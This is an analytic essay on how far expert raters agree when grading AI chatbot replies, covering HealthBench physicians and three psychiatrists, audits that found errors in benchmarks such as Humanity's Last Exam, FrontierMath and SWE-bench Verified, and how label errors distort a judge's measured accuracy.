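The 2.4% is a small amount of level noise. Seven physicians stood out from the rest, but removing their votes lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a company would not solve its disagreement problem by dismissing its strictest physician.

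Medical specialty doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases, 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 25.0% of ophthalmology cases, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

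The criterion affects whether a response passes, since some criteria are harder to meet, but it has much less effect on whether physicians disagree, explaining only about 4% to 7% of the variance. Criteria with more value-laden wording produced somewhat more disagreement, but wording and length together explained about 1% of it. Attempts to predict from the text which cases would split physicians also failed. A model that used simple features such as word counts scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5, and one that used a numerical representation of the full text scored 0.485.

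### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The kind of uncertainty in a question did matter. Separately from the grading, physicians had tagged some of HealthBench's prompts as having reducible or irreducible uncertainty. Uncertainty is *reducible* when the prompt lacks information or is ambiguously worded, so a follow-up question could help. For example, a user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure tablets" without naming the tablets. Uncertainty is *irreducible* when medicine has no clear answer.

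| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds that physicians would split rather than agree unanimously by 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06), and the share of split cases roughly doubled. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). A different set of tags gave a similar result, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases where the prompt lacked enough context, compared with 25.8% where it had enough.

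Surprisingly, physicians do not disagree most when the science is unsettled, possibly because those who know that a question has no settled answer also know that a good response admits this. When a prompt leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician may fill in the gap differently. One might imagine a healthy thirty-year-old and accept the advice, while another imagines an eighty-year-old with kidney disease and rejects it.

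Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling the information gaps could lower disagreement. Their data make this plausible, but nobody tested whether the same physicians would agree more once the missing details were added to the vague prompts. Vague prompts may also differ from complete ones in other ways. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain even if every prompt were complete.

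Response quality also seems to matter. Physicians rarely split on responses that nearly all of them passed, and often split on those with middling or low pass rates. This is partly arithmetic, since physicians can't be split on a criterion they all mark as met. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case in question from the calculation of quality, the relationship weakened but remained, and it too explained about 3%.

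### How much of the residual is disagreement?

The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement among physicians and differences between responses that physicians agree about, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. It is therefore not the share of variance that comes from disagreement alone, although they equate it with pattern noise plus occasion noise.

Suppose two chatbots answer the same question about chest pain, and one tells the user to call an ambulance while the other recommends an antacid. Every physician marks the criterion on emergency referral as met for the first response and not met for the second. The labels vary even though the physicians agree, and since neither the physician nor the criterion explains this variation, it is counted in the residual.

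The published figures allow a rough correction. Code "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The variance within a pair of labels for the same case is 1/2 if they differ and 0 if they match. Since pairs differ 22% of the time, the average variance within cases is 0.11. The total variance is 0.1807, so the share within cases is

$$\frac{0.22/2}{0.1807} \approx 61\%$$

The share of split cases, 22.5%, gives 62% instead. Taking the 61%, the variance divides up roughly as follows:

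| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are harder to meet than others | 16% |
| Some responses are better than others, and physicians agree on which | 23% |
| Some physicians are stricter than others (level noise) | 2% |
| Physicians react differently to the same case, or differently on another day (pattern and occasion noise) | 59% |

Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest part, so Borgohain and Mariathas's main conclusion holds. But about 23 of the 82 points in the residual are real differences between responses, which the physicians were meant to detect.

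### Three psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues used far fewer experts but asked much more of each one. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each responded to 90 invented messages, written as if from people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written which response, rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. These included correctness, empathy, the severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clear a response is about the limits of what an AI can do. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

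The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Even for the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings, it was only 0.22 to 0.56.

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians had met the patients. Low agreement about a few paragraphs of text shouldn't be surprising.

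Disagreement among psychiatrists varied modestly by topic in Jafari and colleagues' study, which measured it as the average distance of a response's three ratings from their mean. The distance was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those about self-harm and 0.461 for those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics, suicide and self-harm, but hallucinations had the highest value in their own comparison of risk types. For scale, ratings of 3, 4 and 4 give a distance of 0.44, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67, and every topic lies between these two. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (its 95% interval is 0.024 to 0.256), but it is only about a seventh of a point.

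The data are consistent with the psychiatrists disagreeing about everything, and somewhat more about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Even so, a one-point difference in rating a reply to a suicidal person can matter far more than the same difference in rating a reply about homework.

After the ratings, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, and the three described different standards.

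Expert A put safety first and asked whether each response could hurt someone. A response that avoided active harm generally passed, even if it had limited therapeutic use. Expert A gave the highest ratings, with a mean of 4.19.

Expert B cared most about whether the response would lead the person to seek help. In this view, a safe but cold reply can fail because the user may close the chat and never try again. Expert B's mean was 3.76.

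Expert C stressed culture and context, since advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. Expert C wanted a chatbot to state its limits explicitly because it has no information about who is using it. Expert C's mean was the lowest, at 3.64.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement won't remove it. The interviews make it hard to dismiss the ratings as careless. They are weaker evidence that the three standards caused the differences, because people can explain their ratings coherently afterwards without having used that reasoning at the time. With one psychiatrist per standard, it's impossible to separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the person. And because each psychiatrist rated each response once, some of the disagreement may be occasion noise, the variation in one person's ratings from one occasion to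 another, rather than a difference in principle.

Jafari and colleagues are also inconsistent about the harm ratings. They first describe 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treat high harm scores as meaning more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that Expert C saw the responses as unusually dangerous. That would mean Expert C considered the average chatbot reply nearly as harmful as the scale allows. If 5 was the best score, as in the rubric, Expert C was the most lenient of the three on harm and the strictest on empathy and boundaries. This would look more like what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call pattern noise across the qualities than like a generally strict rater.

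### A negative alpha without opposite rankings

In the psychiatrist study, ratings of boundaries had an alpha of −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would by chance. Jafari and colleagues explain that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. This suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

A difference in level is a better explanation. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92%, while Expert A used only 3, 4 and 5. To see what this does to alpha, imagine two raters, one who always gives a 4 and one who always gives a 2. The squared difference is 4 on every item. Two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ only half the time, so the expected squared difference is 2, and

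$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{4}{2} = -1$$

This is the lowest possible value for two raters, but here it doesn't reflect opposite rankings, because these two raters didn't rank the responses at all.

Two of the study's results support this reading. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses (96%) that Expert A rated 4. But Expert C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so about 157 of the 170 would be expected even if the two psychiatrists' ratings were unrelated, and the pattern is little evidence that they ranked the responses in opposite orders. The intraclass correlation for the same ratings is 0.087, with an interval from 0.051 to 0.123. Jafari and colleagues used a version that estimates differences in level separately, so the positive value means that, apart from those differences, the psychiatrists agreed slightly on which responses were better. It would have been negative if they had tended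 to reverse each other's order.

Differences in level can still be serious. If a company accepted every response rated 3 or higher, it would accept all 360 responses on boundaries using Expert A's ratings and reject at least 332 of them using Expert C's.

Expert C gave a high grade only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, which few did. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If the psychiatrists had been asked only whether a response contained an explicit reminder, they would probably have agreed almost every time. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but the labels would no longer have shown it.

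### Why do the studies clash?

HealthBench's results differ from the psychiatrists' partly because the two use different measures. HealthBench's 78% is raw agreement, while the psychiatrists' figures are intraclass correlations. About 39% of HealthBench's variance lies between cases, which is roughly equivalent to an intraclass correlation of 0.39. The psychiatrists' coefficient for all eight qualities together was 0.27.

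Even the 0.39 overstates agreement, because it includes the easy differences between criteria. Within a single criterion, differences between responses account for about 23 of 84 points, or 0.28, which is near the top of the psychiatrists' range of 0.09 to 0.30 for single qualities. This is a rough estimate, and it averages over criteria that may differ greatly. But physicians answering narrow yes/no questions don't seem to have been far better at telling good responses from bad ones than psychiatrists using a five-point scale.

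The form of the question clearly makes some difference. Two physicians who would have given a 3 and a 5 can both answer "met" to a yes/no criterion, so it hides disagreements of degree. It also settles in advance what counts, which leaves less room for a general attitude to AI to affect the label. This may be one reason physician identity explained so little in HealthBench. In *CQA-Eval*, the finer answer option "partially agree" added variability but nothing useful. Mental health as a topic can't explain everything, since OpenAI's clinicians also judged mental health responses, and with only two options they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, close to HealthBench's 78%.

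Experts can still agree when they use a graded scale. Clinicians who rated answers on graded scales for MedHELM, another medical benchmark, had an intraclass correlation of 0.43, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. In *RAVEL*, pairs of writing experts who scored AI texts had a kappa of 0.71. Each expert scored nine texts written to the same instruction, which makes it easier to notice when one is much worse than another.

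Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See*, two experts scored the same 60 responses for how far each one soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. The experts and responses were the same for all three, so neither can explain the drop. With only 60 responses, the intervals are wide (0.58 to 0.90 for soothing, 0.04 to 0.64 for endorsement), but they barely overlap.

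The number of experts affects how far the results generalise. One person with unusual standards hardly changes the result from a panel of 186 physicians, but Expert C is one of only three psychiatrists and largely determines how much level noise there appears to be. If strictness follows a bell curve among psychiatrists, a 95% interval for its spread based on three people runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. The narrow intervals that Jafari and colleagues report appear to account for the choice of responses but not the choice of psychiatrists. They call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels, which seems right.

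HealthBench has the opposite weakness. Most cases had only two graders, so when they disagreed, we can't tell whether a dissenting physician belongs to a small minority or to half the profession. Nobody interviewed the physicians either. If they had held three coherent standards, as the psychiatrists did, and had applied them differently from case to case, the resulting disagreement would have been pattern noise and would have been counted in the residual.

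The two studies may partly have found the same cause of disagreement. Expert B pointed out that a rater has to imagine who will receive the response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." This is the missing-context problem from HealthBench. More background about the user could therefore reduce disagreement among psychiatrists too, though it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must always say that it isn't a professional.

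Agreement also depends on which model the experts are grading. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell apart from a human expert's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if experts grade just as carefully. The psychiatrists' disagreement on boundaries was 0.921 points for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4, so an agreement figure for one chatbot may not apply to its successor.

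Some studies report agreement about systems rather than single answers. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found intraclass correlations as high as 0.95 between automated judges and human experts, in the same field where three psychiatrists reached at most 0.30. But the study first averaged each model's ratings over 1,000 conversations, which removes most of the noise. If real differences between models have a variance of 1 and everything else in a single rating has a variance of 4, the coefficient for single ratings is $1/(1+4) = 0.20$. Averaging over 100 conversations per model raises it to $1/(1+0.04) = 0.96$, although no individual rating is more reliable.

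The law students show the same effect on a small scale. They agreed little on single responses (alpha of about 0.1), but all three students ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. Similarly, a company's pharmacists may well all agree on which of two chatbots is better, even if they disagree about whether a particular patient got good advice.

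## When can experts agree and still be wrong?

Two pharmacists who give a response the same label may both have made the same mistake. Usually nobody looks into it when they agree, though somebody probably would if they gave opposite labels. Kappa and alpha can't detect shared mistakes, because they only compare labels with other labels.

### Shared training and shared taste

In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave encainide or flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. A panel of cardiologists would probably have agreed to reject a chatbot that advised against the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients given the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. An individual cardiologist had little chance of noticing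 the extra deaths, since some patients die after a heart attack whatever they take.

Experts may also all like features that have little to do with correctness. Ayers and colleagues (2023) had licensed health professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions with answers that physicians had written on a public forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' answers. The researchers didn't vary the length or check accuracy separately, so we can't tell how much of the preference was for better advice and how much was for longer, more polished text.

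In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a charming actor to lecture psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators on game theory in medical education. The lecture was deliberately contradictory and had almost no content, yet his audiences rated it favourably. They weren't experts in game theory, and the experiment had no sensible lecture for comparison, but they were professionals judging a talk about the education of professionals.

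### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Raters can agree because the people who wrote their rubric settled the hard questions before anyone labeled a response. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots reply to people with psychosis. Four models each replied to 16 messages based on published case descriptions. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists helped develop seven yes/no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two raters then applied every criterion to all 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80.

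Neither rater had clinical training or professional experience with psychosis. Their agreement is good evidence that people can apply the criteria consistently after some guidance from clinicians, but not that the criteria describe a safe reply.

One criterion counts it as a fault if the reply challenges or questions the delusion. If the clinicians had decided that a gentle challenge was desirable, the raters could have given the same labels, and kappa would still be 0.80. It isn't obvious which decision is right. Reese and colleagues argue that a challenge could make the user search for further justification, but they also cite guidelines under which clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Another criterion counts any advice other than seeking professional help as a fault, presumably including a suggestion to phone a friend.

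The way the researchers developed the criteria also favoured agreement. They tried them on three practice cases and rewrote the definitions on which raters agreed poorly. This is sensible, but it may favour features of a reply that are easy to see. When three language models later voted on each judgment, their kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 for whether it embellished the delusion, which is arguably closer to the danger that prompted the study.

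Pooling seven different questions into one kappa can raise it further. Suppose two raters answer "yes" at random 90% of the time to one question and 10% of the time to another. They will agree on about 82% of labels for each question, which is the agreement expected by chance, so the kappa for each is 0. But half of the pooled labels are "yes", so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50% and the pooled kappa is $(0.82 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.64$. The effect is probably smaller in the psychosis study, but the kappa for each criterion is safer to rely on than the overall one.

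Reese and colleagues compared their automated judges with the consensus of two briefed laypeople, and the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75. They acknowledge that clinically trained raters might make the ratings more valid, and they plan to use such raters in future.

### When does expert judgment deserve trust?

Psychologists have disagreed about whether expertise requires agreement. In *Expert Judgment* (1974), Hillel Einhorn argued that it does. People who claim to be able to read a biopsy slide should see similar things in it, and each should see the same thing when shown the slide again. Einhorn called these necessary conditions. If experts fail them, some of their judgments must be wrong, but they can meet both conditions and still be wrong.

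Einhorn's earlier data illustrate the difference between a consistent judgment and a useful one. For a 1972 study, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and rated several visible signs and then the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients had since died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall severity ratings did not predict survival, but the ratings of separate signs did, to some extent, once he combined them statistically. This is an argument for asking experts narrow questions, as HealthBench does, but Einhorn could only work out how to combine the answers because he knew how long the patients had lived.

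David Weiss and James Shanteau rejected agreement as a criterion in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003). A group can agree on an error, and the one person who dissents may be the best expert in the room. They proposed to judge each expert alone, by two abilities. A good judge gives different ratings to things that differ (discrimination) and the same rating to the same thing on another occasion (consistency). If an expert rates $n$ items $r$ times each, their index, known as CWS, is

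$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\dfrac{r}{n-1}\sum_i (\bar x_i - \bar x)^2}{\dfrac{1}{n(r-1)}\sum_i\sum_t (x_{it} - \bar x_i)^2}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the rating of item $i$ on occasion $t$, $\bar x_i$ is the average rating of that item, and $\bar x$ is the average of all ratings. The numerator measures discrimination and the denominator measures inconsistency.

Suppose a pharmacist rates three responses twice, giving 5 and 4 to the first, 3 and 3 to the second, and 1 and 2 to the third. Her CWS is 13.5. A colleague rates the same responses 4 and 3, 3 and 4, and 3 and 3. He is as inconsistent as she is, but he barely distinguishes the responses, so his CWS is 0.5.

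The index needs no reference labels, which helps when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't show what a rater is responding to. A pharmacist who rated every response by its length would discriminate perfectly and never contradict herself. The index also requires repeat ratings, so nobody can calculate it for the experts in HealthBench or in Jafari and colleagues' study.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree about expertise, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. A nurse on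 a ward for premature babies can learn the early signs of infection because the signs are real and the baby soon gets worse or better. Someone who picks stocks gets plenty of feedback, but the cues predict too little. Kahneman and Klein add that experts' confidence is a poor guide to which of these situations they are in.

### Rating a reply without seeing what happens

A pharmacist who labels a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen and blood thinners has good reasons to believe that the combination can cause bleeding, including evidence from clinical trials and perhaps from her own patients. The interaction is a stable fact about the drugs, and her profession has had feedback about it.

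Labeling an answer usually also requires the expert to predict whether a patient she has never met will understand it, believe it and act on it. She never finds out whether the patient stopped taking ibuprofen or ended up in hospital, so after a thousand labels she may be faster and more confident without being any better at this prediction.

Kahneman and Klein call expertise fractionated when professionals have real skill at some of their tasks but not others. A pharmacist who can spot a dangerous drug combination may not be able to predict how patients will react to a paragraph of text. Counselling patients in person helps her prepare somewhat, but there she can see when someone looks confused.

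When annotators do get feedback, it is often about whether their labels agree with other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a coding benchmark for which a team of engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully. Other developers had to pass a test based on these tasks before joining the project, and they received detailed feedback along the way. Such training makes labels more consistent, but if the engineers who wrote the test have a blind spot, the other developers will learn it too.

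### Three audits of experts' answers

It's hard to know how often experts are wrong about chatbot replies, because there is rarely anything better to check their judgments against. Exam questions and programming tasks are easier to check, and audits of three well-known AI benchmarks have found many errors in material that experts had written or approved.

**Humanity's Last Exam** (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Experts submitted questions for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. A filter kept the questions that leading models failed, and other experts then reviewed them.

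FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent searched the published literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts took part in the assessment. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that would probably be a solid rather than a gas. Only a few atoms of it have ever existed, each for a fraction of a second.

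Published papers can be wrong, so an answer that contradicts one may still be correct. FutureHouse also used its own software for the audit and looked at only two fields. Phan and colleagues later ran another review of questions on biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, which is lower than FutureHouse's figure but still high for an answer key.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The exam also filtered out questions that models answered correctly, which probably raised the share of wrong answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never give any of the wrong official answers. Removing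 the questions the models got "right" leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

A company that has only its own pharmacists' labels can expect something similar. If the chatbot is good, the pharmacists will be wrong more often on the responses where it disagrees with them than on the rest. Checking only those responses would bias the chatbot's score, because it can raise the score but never lower it.

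A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by several language models, and final decisions by experts at Alibaba. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions, some with changes only to the explanation. The other 689 remained uncertain.

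After the revision, models scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher on the whole text-only set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or official answer had changed. These gains imply that the auditors changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only items. The seven models in the main results kept the same order on the full set, apart from a tie that the revision broke. The old answers therefore understated the models' abilities but were still adequate for ranking them.

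The higher scores don't independently confirm the corrections, because models' own answers were part of the evidence. Some official answers may therefore have moved towards the answers models tend to give. A few corrections are also debatable. One question was about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them, and the task was to give the share accepted when the same model plays both parts. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors carry out the two calculations slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

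FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid but waited for human review before releasing corrected scores. The June update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, for a total of 42%. Of the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

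That 42% combines wrong answers with flaws in the wording, and the list of changes doesn't separate them. Epoch AI also doesn't describe how the human reviewers worked or how often they disagreed. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so outsiders can check only a few of the corrections. Still, a specialist may need hours or days to solve one of these problems, and a reviewer with less time will have to trust the author on some steps.

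SWE-bench Verified comes closest to a test of unanimous expert agreement. Models try to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check the results. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier one, with three developers for each task. OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the final benchmark contains 500 of the rest.

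OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark, although three out of three experts had previously passed each one.

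Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution fails if it gives the function any other name. Such a flaw is easy to overlook until someone has seen a good solution fail. The engineers in the second audit already knew that a strong model had struggled with these tasks.

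The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The other 362 may contain flaws that didn't prevent o3 from solving them, including tests that accept bad solutions. OpenAI doesn't report how often the six engineers agreed. The Decoder points out that the company may have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals did well.

The audit also found signs that a model had matched a faulty reference by learning the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. If a system agrees too often with a reference known to be wrong, there is reason to suspect that it saw the answers in training.

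### What pushes experts in the same direction?

Experts who make independent mistakes tend to disagree, which leaves some trace in the labels, but a bias that affects all of the experts leaves no trace. Several features of how companies collect labels could cause such a bias.

*Payment and recruitment.* Murrie and colleagues (2013) hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files, and led them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, especially on an instrument that leaves more to the assessor's judgment. Pharmacists recruited and paid by a chatbot's maker could favour it in the same way, although I know of no such experiment on people who grade chatbots. Payment can also encourage faulty questions. The prizes for Humanity's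 Last Exam encouraged questions that models would fail, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Experts can agree and still be wrong when they see a model's draft first. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

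Biro and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a chatbot's replies. They gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with drafted answers to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians missed about two thirds of them. No group wrote answers without drafts, so the study doesn't show how many errors the drafts caused. But it suggests that a physician's approval of a ready-made answer is weaker evidence than the same answer written independently. Studies like *ProSearch*, in which experts check labels a model has already produced, may have the same problem.

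Experts may judge a text differently when they think it comes from an AI. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, though human experts wrote all of it. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but physicians with less X-ray experience did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses worse under either label, so a radiologist could rate supposed AI advice lower and still follow its mistakes.

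Removing the label from an AI's answer may not hide that an AI wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use language models for writing to identify AI-written articles. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on one article out of 300. A psychiatrist who uses chatbots every day may recognise their style just as easily, in which case a comparison designed to be blind would not be.

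Experts may agree in their ratings because they share a view on whether AI belongs in their field. Yang and colleagues (2025) had 276 clinicians read about a physician making a treatment decision. Those who read a version that didn't mention AI rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7. The rating was 4.99 if the physician used AI only to verify a decision, and 3.79 if the physician relied mainly on generative AI. These clinicians were judging a colleague, not a text, but a similar attitude could lower their ratings of any chatbot. That attitude would be hard to distinguish from a considered standard, such as one psychiatrist's requirement in Jafari and colleagues' study that a chatbot say explicitly that it isn't a professional.

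These biases can affect ratings in opposite directions. Seeing a draft draws experts towards the model's answer, while dislike of AI lowers their ratings. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel out, and a panel of only enthusiasts or only sceptics could agree closely because its members share a bias.

### Are experts still the best reference available?

Experts are probably still the best available judges of many questions. The audits are evidence of expert error, but experts also found and corrected many of those errors when they had more time, more colleagues and better clues about where to look. When three developers missed a faulty test, OpenAI turned to six engineers and a further team. It also concluded that the field increasingly needs tasks that domain experts write in private and trained reviewers grade as a whole, despite the cost.

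The alternatives to expert judgment also have problems. Non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' study did little better than chance on law and medicine questions. A language model can check thousands of answers, and the FrontierMath review suggests it can find errors that mathematicians missed. But if models also decide the final labels, the score may increasingly measure how closely one model resembles another.

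Some questions do have a better reference than an expert's opinion. A trial can show whether a heart drug saves lives, and a computer can check a formal proof. A company could take the maximum dose of ibuprofen from official guidance and save its pharmacists for questions that no table answers, such as whether a reply has left out a warning that this patient needed. (Whether experts should also decide what patients ought to value is a separate question.)

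Experts can be the best available reference and still not be a good one on every item. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, even with several groups of specialists. In engineering and the humanities, most answers that failed the first check were eventually labeled uncertain rather than wrong, partly because the auditors were deliberately cautious in fields where correctness is hard to establish. Zhai and colleagues published the unsettled questions separately, noting what made each one uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

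## What does expert disagreement do to the score?

Alignment accuracy counts the reference label as correct. When experts disagree, or agree on a mistake, some reference labels will be wrong, and a system can lose points for a correct answer. How much this distorts the score depends mostly on whether the system makes the same mistakes as the experts.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Take a judge match on "acceptable" or "not acceptable" labels. Suppose the judge is right with probability $a$, and each reference label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the judge does. The judge matches the label if both are right or, since there are only two possible verdicts, if both are wrong:

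$$A_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8, which is the factor $1-2e$. A perfect judge scores only 90%, while one that flips coins still gets 50%. (The formula also works for an approval rate, if $a$ is the share of responses that really are acceptable.)

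Random mistakes like these don't change which judge is better on average, but they make it harder to tell in a small sample. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item. For the judge that is right 90% of the time, a standard variance calculation gives

$$\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{(1-0.2)^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 2.6$$

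so the company's 200 labelled responses would be worth about 78 clean ones.

A system can also be more accurate than its reference labels. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when those filters were trained on the same kind of labels. If a filter is wrong on 1% of emails and the labels are wrong on 5%, the filter scores about 94%, and wrong labels account for about five out of six mismatches.

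If someone knows $e$, they can reverse the formula to get $a = (A_{\text{obs}} - e)/(1-2e)$, but this is only safe when the mistakes are independent. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment with film reviews in which the researchers deliberately corrupted about 5% of the labels. A model that was right on 94.2% of the clean test reviews scored 90.1% on the corrupted test set, close to the 89.8% that the formula predicts.

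### Mistakes that the system shares

Now let $b$ be the share of items that both the system and the reference label get wrong. With two possible verdicts,

$$A_{\text{obs}} = a - e + 2b$$

With $a$ still at 90% and $e$ at 10%, $b$ is 1% and the score is 82% if the mistakes are independent. If they never coincide, the score is 80%. If the system makes exactly the experts' mistakes, $b$ is 10% and the score is 100%, ten points more than a system that is always right would get.

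Lam and Stork also derived bounds on the true error rate when the labeller and the system are not independent. With two possible verdicts, the true accuracy differs from the score by at most the label error rate, $e$. A score of 82% with 10% label error is therefore consistent with any true accuracy from 72% to 92%.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a condition under which the score can only understate a system's accuracy. On items where the reference label is wrong, the system must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible verdicts, this means it repeats fewer than half of the experts' mistakes. Nobody can check this from the labels alone, because they don't show which ones are wrong.

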